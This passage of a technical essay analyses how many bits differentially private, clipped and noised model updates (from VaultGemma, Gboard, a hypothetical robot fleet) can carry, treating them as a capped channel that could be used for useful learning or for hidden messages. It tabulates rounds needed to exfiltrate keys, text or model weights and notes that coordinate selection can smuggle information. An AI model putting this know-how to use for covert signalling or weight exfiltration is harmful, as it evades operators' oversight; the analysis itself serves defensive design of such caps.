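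Converting ρ into a multiplier for the whole run makes such systems easier to compare. *An Inversion Theorem for Buffered Linear Toeplitz (BLT) Matrices* (2025) does this with the earlier relation ρ = 1/(2z²), where z is now the multiplier after allowing for the correlation. For the British English model, z is 1.02, so everything one device contributes over the 980 rounds is about as well hidden as a single export at z = 1. By the guessing bound, the chance of correctly guessing a yes-or-no secret on the device could rise from 50% to 84%, but only to 57% for the Brazilian model with the lowest limit.

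### A billion-parameter language model

VaultGemma's limit of 1.9 bits per round applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its training set has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. If training draws evenly from all of them, a sequence appears in about four of the 100,000 batches, which gives the total of 7.8 bits in the table. If an observer does not know which batches contain the sequence, the limit is about 0.003 bits.

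These figures can be higher for a person who wrote part of the training data. A long document fills several sequences, and the guarantee applies to each one separately. The sampling can also include a document up to seven times, and seven copies of a sequence raise the author's limit from 7.8 bits to about 55. Because each example is clipped separately, a sender who controlled an entire batch of 518,000 sequences could pass up to 4.7 billion bits in one step.

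How much an observer can learn also depends on what they can see. Google computed each batch in 64 parts and added a share of the noise to each part. If the shares are equal, someone inside the data centre who saw the separate parts could learn up to 122 bits about a sequence from one step, whereas the public sees only the finished model.

The developers tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, even when they allowed a 10% difference, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised some. This fits the limit, because fifty tokens drawn at random from VaultGemma's vocabulary contain about 900 bits, far more than the model can hold about one sequence. Ordinary text is more predictable and contains fewer bits, so the test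 is weaker evidence for common phrases.

### Why ε does not give the bits per round

Many papers report only the privacy parameter ε for a whole training run. Wei and colleagues explain that the software calculates ε from the number of rounds T, the noise multiplier z, the sampling rate q and δ. Different combinations of these inputs can give the same ε, so readers cannot recover them from ε alone.

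When z is above about 1 and training lasts many rounds, the relation is roughly

ε ≈ c · q · √(T · ln(1/δ))/z,

where c is a constant. Solving for z and putting the result into the capacity limit gives

0.72 · ε²/(c² · q² · T · ln(1/δ)) bits per round.

At a fixed ε, halving the sampling rate therefore quadruples the bits per round, and doubling the number of rounds halves them.

The published figures show how little we can infer from ε. The first three rows below are projections by Pelikan and colleagues for populations of different sizes. The next two are from a table McMahan and colleagues calculated for a million users, and the last is for VaultGemma, using the sampling rate estimated above.

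| Sampling rate | Rounds | z | ε | Bits per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0295 | 2,006 | 0.61 | 42 | 1.9 |
| 0.00295 | 2,034 | 0.61 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.000295 | 3,390 | 0.61 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.95 | 0.080 |
| 0.00004 | 100,000 | 0.61 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

In the speech projections, ε falls from 42 to 3.7 while the bits per round stay the same. ε is about 2 in all of the last three rows, but the bits per round differ by a factor of 24.

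The way training chooses its batches also affects the ε at which it reaches a given loss. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on medical abstracts, for 512 rounds and with ε between 1 and 16. With the same method of correlating noise, the paper's best way of choosing batches matched the training loss of an established one at an ε 9% to 39% lower. Most of that improvement comes from a tighter calculation of ε for a given amount of noise.

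### How many rounds a secret takes

In the large systems, the total for a single contributor ranges from a fraction of a bit to about 13 bits, a tenth of a 128-bit key. The exception is the speech recogniser as trained, where one round could carry about three pages of text, at 3,000 characters per page and 8 bits per character.

The next table gives the minimum number of rounds needed for a 99% chance of recovering secrets of different sizes. It assumes that the sender takes part in every round, that clipping applies to everything the sender contributes, and that each round has fresh noise. The model weights are a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each.

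| Secret | z = 0.0031 | z = 0.61 | z = 1 | z = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer, 1 bit | 1 | 3 | 6 | 266 |
| Cryptographic key, 128 bits | 1 | 90 | 237 | 11,600 |
| Page of text, 24,000 bits | 1 | 12,900 | 34,100 | 1.67 million |
| Model weights, 16 billion bits | 209,000 | 8.4 billion | 22 billion | 1.1 trillion |

At any multiplier from 0.61 upwards, copying the weights of a model through its updates would take billions of rounds. Even at z = 0.0031, with one export per day, it would take more than 570 years. A key is much easier to send. At z = 0.61 it could take as few as 90 rounds, or three months of daily exports. (A sender who compressed the page of text could send it in fewer rounds than the table gives.)

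### A robot with the same multipliers

When a robot exports its own update without combining it with updates from other robots, the operators must add all the noise to that one update. The following scenarios are hypothetical. They use the robot-control model described earlier, which has 3.62 billion parameters in its full version and about 120 million in its compact version. The robot exports one clipped update per week for a year, with fresh noise each time.

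| Source of the multiplier | z | Bits per export, full model | Bits per export, compact version | Bits in a year | Greatest chance of guessing a 128-bit key after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, noise on the sum | 7 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.77 | 10⁻³³ |
| Reddit model | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 38 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| VaultGemma | 0.61 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 99 | 0.09 |
| Gboard, noise on the average | 0.0011 | 622,000 | 620,000 | 32 million | almost 1 |

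In the last row, the noise on the single update is as small, relative to the update's length, as the noise on the Gboard average. The Gboard server divides its noise among 6,500 devices, so the noise on the average has a standard deviation of 7/6,500, or 0.0011, times the clipping norm. If the robot's operators chose that level because it is known to work for training, a year's 52 exports could carry about 1,300 pages of text. At z = 7, they could carry less than one bit in total, but the noise relative to the update would be 6,500 times as large as in the Gboard average.

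## What the cap costs useful learning

At z = 7, a year of weekly exports from one robot carries at most 0.77 bits. This cap applies equally to useful learning and hidden messages, because both go through the same channel. The number of parameters hardly affects the cap, but it strongly affects how much can be learned within it. For an exported update to contain as much signal power as noise power, the channel must carry half a bit per parameter, or 500,000 bits for a model with a million parameters.

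### How much of an update gets through

At z = 1, the noise on a million-parameter update is about 1,000 times as long as the update, so the exported update points about 89.94 degrees away from the true one. A recipient who added it to a model would move its parameters in a nearly random direction.

As before, let s = 1/(d z²) be the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose honest updates have length S and are equally likely to point in any direction. The best estimate of the true update is then the exported update multiplied by s/(1 + s). On average, this recovers a fraction s/(1 + s) of the true update's squared length, which is half at s = 1 and a millionth in the example above.

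No cleverer method of transmission would help much. Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that an approximate copy of something requires. For a Gaussian vector, recovering a fraction f of the squared length takes

(d/2) · log₂(1/(1 − f)) bits.

Setting f to s/(1 + s) gives the capacity formula exactly, so the channel is as efficient as possible. However, 0.72 bits is too little information to determine a million unknown numbers.

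A hidden message needs far fewer bits than honest learning, which has to convey a vector the recipient has never seen. The message's sender and recipient can agree on a short list of possible updates in advance, so the recipient only has to work out which one was sent.

### One machine, a thousand or a million

Equal power is a convenient benchmark, though not a strict requirement for learning. With a million parameters, there are three ways to reach it.

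For its update to have as much power as the noise, a single machine has to reduce the noise to z = 0.001. Alternatively, n machines can send their updates to a server that adds noise once, to the sum. At z = 1, that noise has length about 1,000 S. If the updates all agree, their sum has length nS, so 1,000 machines are enough. If every machine adds its own noise instead, the total noise grows to about √n · 1,000 S, and equal power takes a million machines.

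| Where the noise goes | z | Machines needed | Limit for one machine (bits per round) | Limit for all machines together (bits per round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a single machine's update | 0.001 | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Once, on the sum | 1 | 1,000 | 0.72 | 500,000 |
| On every machine's update | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.72 | 500,000 |

(The last column is for an observer who sees only the sum. In the bottom row, an observer who saw every export separately could learn up to 721,000 bits.)

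A useful sum carries half a million bits in all three cases. Adding machines reduces the share each one controls, which protects against a few compromised machines but not against a fleet that runs the same tampered program.

The machines' updates also have to point in similar directions. If only a tenth of each update's length lies in a shared direction, the number of machines needed rises to 10,000 with noise on the sum and 100 million with noise on every update. *VaultGemma* has the same problem with training examples instead of machines. The noise on each batch is about 19,400 times as long as one clipped gradient, but a batch contains about 518,000 gradients, so the shared signal matches the noise if each gradient has 3.75% of its length in the common direction.

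Operators can use a larger batch to improve learning, to hide each example better, or both. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* reports that, at a fixed ε and δ, the required z grows with the square root of the batch size when z is above about 1 and training makes many passes over the data. Doubling the batch then reduces the noise on the averaged update by 29% and halves each example's capacity limit per round. The paper also reports that z changes little with batch size when it is below about 1, so almost all the benefit of a larger batch goes to learning.

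### A utility bound from 2021

Kim, Günlü and Schaefer expressed the cost of dimension as a formula in *Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy*. In their system, K users clip their gradients and add their own noise before a server averages them. If the users have equal amounts of data and equal noise, the expected loss after T rounds exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

(μG²/(λ²T)) · max(2, 1 + d z²/K).

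G is the greatest gradient length, and μ and λ are upper and lower limits on the curvature of the loss.

The noise weakens this guarantee only when d z²/K exceeds 1, the point of equal power. With a million parameters and z = 1, a million users get the same guarantee as they would without noise, but a single user needs 500,000 times as many rounds to get it. In the paper's example, with 10,000 parameters and 100 users, even the lowest noise considered makes the guarantee about 50 times weaker.

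The bound applies to strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and neural networks do not have such losses. The proof also assumes that every user's gradient points towards the shared optimum. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, so the true loss could be much lower.

*Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of DP-SGD for linear regression, a simple convex problem. The bound has two terms. One is d/N, the ordinary error of estimating d parameters from N data points, and the other comes from the noise and also grows with d. A tighter analysis therefore can't remove the dependence on d in this case. The paper proposes using a hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's parameters, to avoid adding noise to every parameter at every step. In theory, this can do substantially better in some high-dimensional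 problems, but in the worst case its error grows at the same rate as the lower bound for DP-SGD.

### Exporting fewer coordinates

An operator can shrink the update by training only a small adapter or by projecting it onto fewer coordinates. At a fixed z, neither method changes the capacity much.

The benefit is a shorter noise vector, so the operator can use a larger z while keeping signal and noise power equal. With k coordinates, the powers are equal at z = 1/√k, and the update can carry k/2 bits.

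| Exported coordinates | z for equal power | Bits per export |
|---|---|---|
| 3.62 billion (full robot model) | 0.000017 | 1.81 billion |
| 120 million (compact version) | 0.000091 | 60 million |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50 |

The compact robot update is still far too large for a strict cap. Its sixty million bits, or 7.5 megabytes, could hold several books in plain text.

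Updating fewer coordinates also discards any signal in the dropped ones. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) gives a rule for one training step, which is to drop coordinates if their signal energy is less than the noise energy saved. For a single machine with a million parameters and z = 1, dropping half the coordinates saves 500,000 S² of noise energy and loses at most S² of signal energy. But dropping every coordinate would also count as an improvement under this rule, so it can be used to identify excessive noise, but not to judge whether the remaining update is useful.

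A better guide is the share of signal energy kept divided by the share of coordinates kept. Zhang and Xie found that the top 10% of coordinates held 86.4% of the gradient energy, so keeping only those would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 8.6. A random 10% would keep about a tenth of both the signal energy and the noise energy, so the signal-to-noise ratio would stay the same.

They tested this by training image classifiers from scratch. After a short warm-up on all coordinates, one version continued with the coordinates that had the highest scores, and another with a random set of the same size. These are the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

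| ε | All coordinates | Random set | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |

Most of the improvement came from using fewer coordinates rather than choosing them well. This is surprising because a random set should not improve the ratio. One possible explanation is that the learning rate was too high for the noise on the full update, in which case smaller steps might have helped as much. On the easier MNIST digits, the chosen set improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points at ε = 1 and 0.3 at ε = 8.

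The evidence for an earlier version of the method is weaker. In *AdaDPIGU* (2025), the same two researchers kept 60% of the coordinates and reported 73.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. Their model without privacy noise reached only 71.12%, which suggests a weak baseline. They also infer that gradients are sparse from the finding that over 99% of the values lay between −0.01 and 0.01. But a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a million coordinates would have a magnitude of only 0.001 on each, so small values alone do not show that the signal is concentrated in a few coordinates.

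The choice of coordinates can carry a message. If a machine selects 1,000 of a million coordinates and lists them without noise, the selection can convey about 11,400 bits, compared with 500 bits for the noised values when signal and noise have equal power. Zhang and Xie's 2026 method avoids this problem by choosing coordinates from gradients that already contain noise. An operator could also fix the list in advance.

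### Larger models and private training

Language models trained with differential privacy show the effect of dimension at a larger scale. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters under 18 levels of noise. They predicted learning from the noise on the average gradient, which is z divided by the batch size, in units of S. For signal and noise to have equal power, this ratio must be about 0.00047 in the smallest model and 0.000036 in the largest. At the same z, the largest model therefore needs a batch 13 times as big.

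McKenna and colleagues found that the best model size for a given amount of computation was typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Extra computation sometimes brought little or no improvement unless the dataset or the privacy budget also grew. All their training runs used batches of 1,024, and they calculated the privacy of larger batches afterwards, so their results for larger batches are partly projections.

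The cap still limits useful learning even when the batch is very large. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), the 2019 model GPT-2 matches VaultGemma on a set of science articles from Wikipedia. GPT-2 trained on far less data, and its training set excluded Wikipedia. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters to VaultGemma's one billion, and nobody has trained an exact copy of VaultGemma without the noise.

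Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, asked how little noise can still hide whether a record was in the training data. They studied one pass through shuffled data, divided into M batches, with an observer who sees every noised update. They proved that the observer can detect the record fairly reliably unless z is at least 1/√(2 ln M). For 100,000 batches, this threshold is 0.21, and below it the observer can keep both the false-alarm rate and the missed-detection rate to about 27% or less, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

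At the threshold z = 1/√(2 ln M), the capacity limit of 0.72/z² equals log₂ M, the number of bits needed to identify which of the M batches contained the record. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at this level already reduced accuracy substantially.

### If only a few directions matter

Equal power over the whole vector may be too strict a benchmark. If the loss depends on only a few directions in parameter space, noise in the other directions changes the parameters without making the model worse. Suppose 100 directions out of a million matter and z = 0.1. The whole noise vector is then 100 times as long as the update, but its component in the important directions is only about the same length as the update. Honest learning needs about 50 bits per export in this case, and the cap is 72 bits. Equal power over the whole vector would raise the cap to half a million bits.

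In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022), Li, Liu and colleagues gave this argument a mathematical basis. For convex losses, the worst-case error of private training grows with √d. They proved that the error need not depend on d if gradients are concentrated enough that the part of any gradient outside the k most important directions shrinks at least as fast as k^(−c), for some c greater than ½.

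They then fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of a pretrained language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy was about 90% at ε = 8, compared with 92% without privacy. To see how many directions mattered, they collected gradients from 2,000 training steps and found the directions in which these varied most. When they repeated the private training with the gradients projected onto the top 100 directions, but still added noise to all 7 million parameters, the model performed as well as before.

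This is good evidence that useful learning is possible despite a very poor overall ratio, at least when fine-tuning a model that already understands language. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. The strengths of the directions (their singular values) fell roughly as k^(−0.6). If that trend continued, the part of the gradients outside the top k directions would shrink only as about k^(−0.1), much more slowly than the theorem requires. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not fully validate the condition. They also note that image classifiers of similar size lose a lot of accuracy when trained privately from scratch.

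The experiment also added noise to averages over many examples, so it does not show that a robot could teach others a new skill through a single update at z = 0.1. A skill that the original model lacks might need more directions than classifying reviews as positive or negative does.

An operator who knew the important directions could project the update onto them and discard the rest. *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021) presents algorithms for finding such directions from private data. But if only the robot has the relevant data, information about the directions must also pass through the capped channel. Describing one arbitrary direction in a million-dimensional space well enough to recover half its squared length takes 500,000 bits. To keep the cap strict, the operator would have to find the directions from public data, simulations or earlier training that did not involve secrets.

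### Averaging over many rounds

Another possible approach is to keep the noise strong and average many exports. If a machine sends the same honest update T times with fresh noise, averaging preserves the signal and shrinks the noise by a factor of √T. Signal and noise have equal power after d z² exports. The table shows the result for weekly exports at z = 1.

| Exported coordinates | Exports needed | Time | Limit on total bits |
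|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.9 years | 72 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 years | 721 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 19,000 years | 721,000 |
| 120 million | 120 million | 2.3 million years | 87 million |

Averaging many exports does recover the signal, but each export also adds to the total that a dishonest sender could convey. Averaging is slightly worse than a single export with less noise. With a million coordinates, one export at z = 0.001 gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as a million exports at z = 1, but its limit is 500,000 bits instead of 721,000. The limit is higher with many exports because a dishonest sender can use a different direction in every round, whereas honest averaging repeats the same one.

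The 2021 utility bound leads to the same conclusion. For one machine under strong noise, the guaranteed excess loss is close to μG²d z²/(λ²T). The capacity limit over all rounds, I, is T/(2z²) nats, so the guarantee becomes

μG²d/(2λ²I).

The number of rounds and the noise multiplier no longer appear separately in the bound. To halve the guaranteed excess loss, the operator has to double the total number of bits allowed, however many exports share them. Kim and colleagues observe a similar effect for differential privacy. At a fixed privacy level, the noise variance has to rise in proportion to the number of rounds, so the guarantee levels off however long training continues.

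The average improves faster when the noise cancels between rounds. In the Gemma experiments from *Better Batches, Better Privacy*, which trained only a small adapter, the training loss fell almost linearly with the error from the noise, across five ways of choosing batches and correlating noise. But the cancellation also helps an observer, so the operator has to calculate the cap from the whitened noise.
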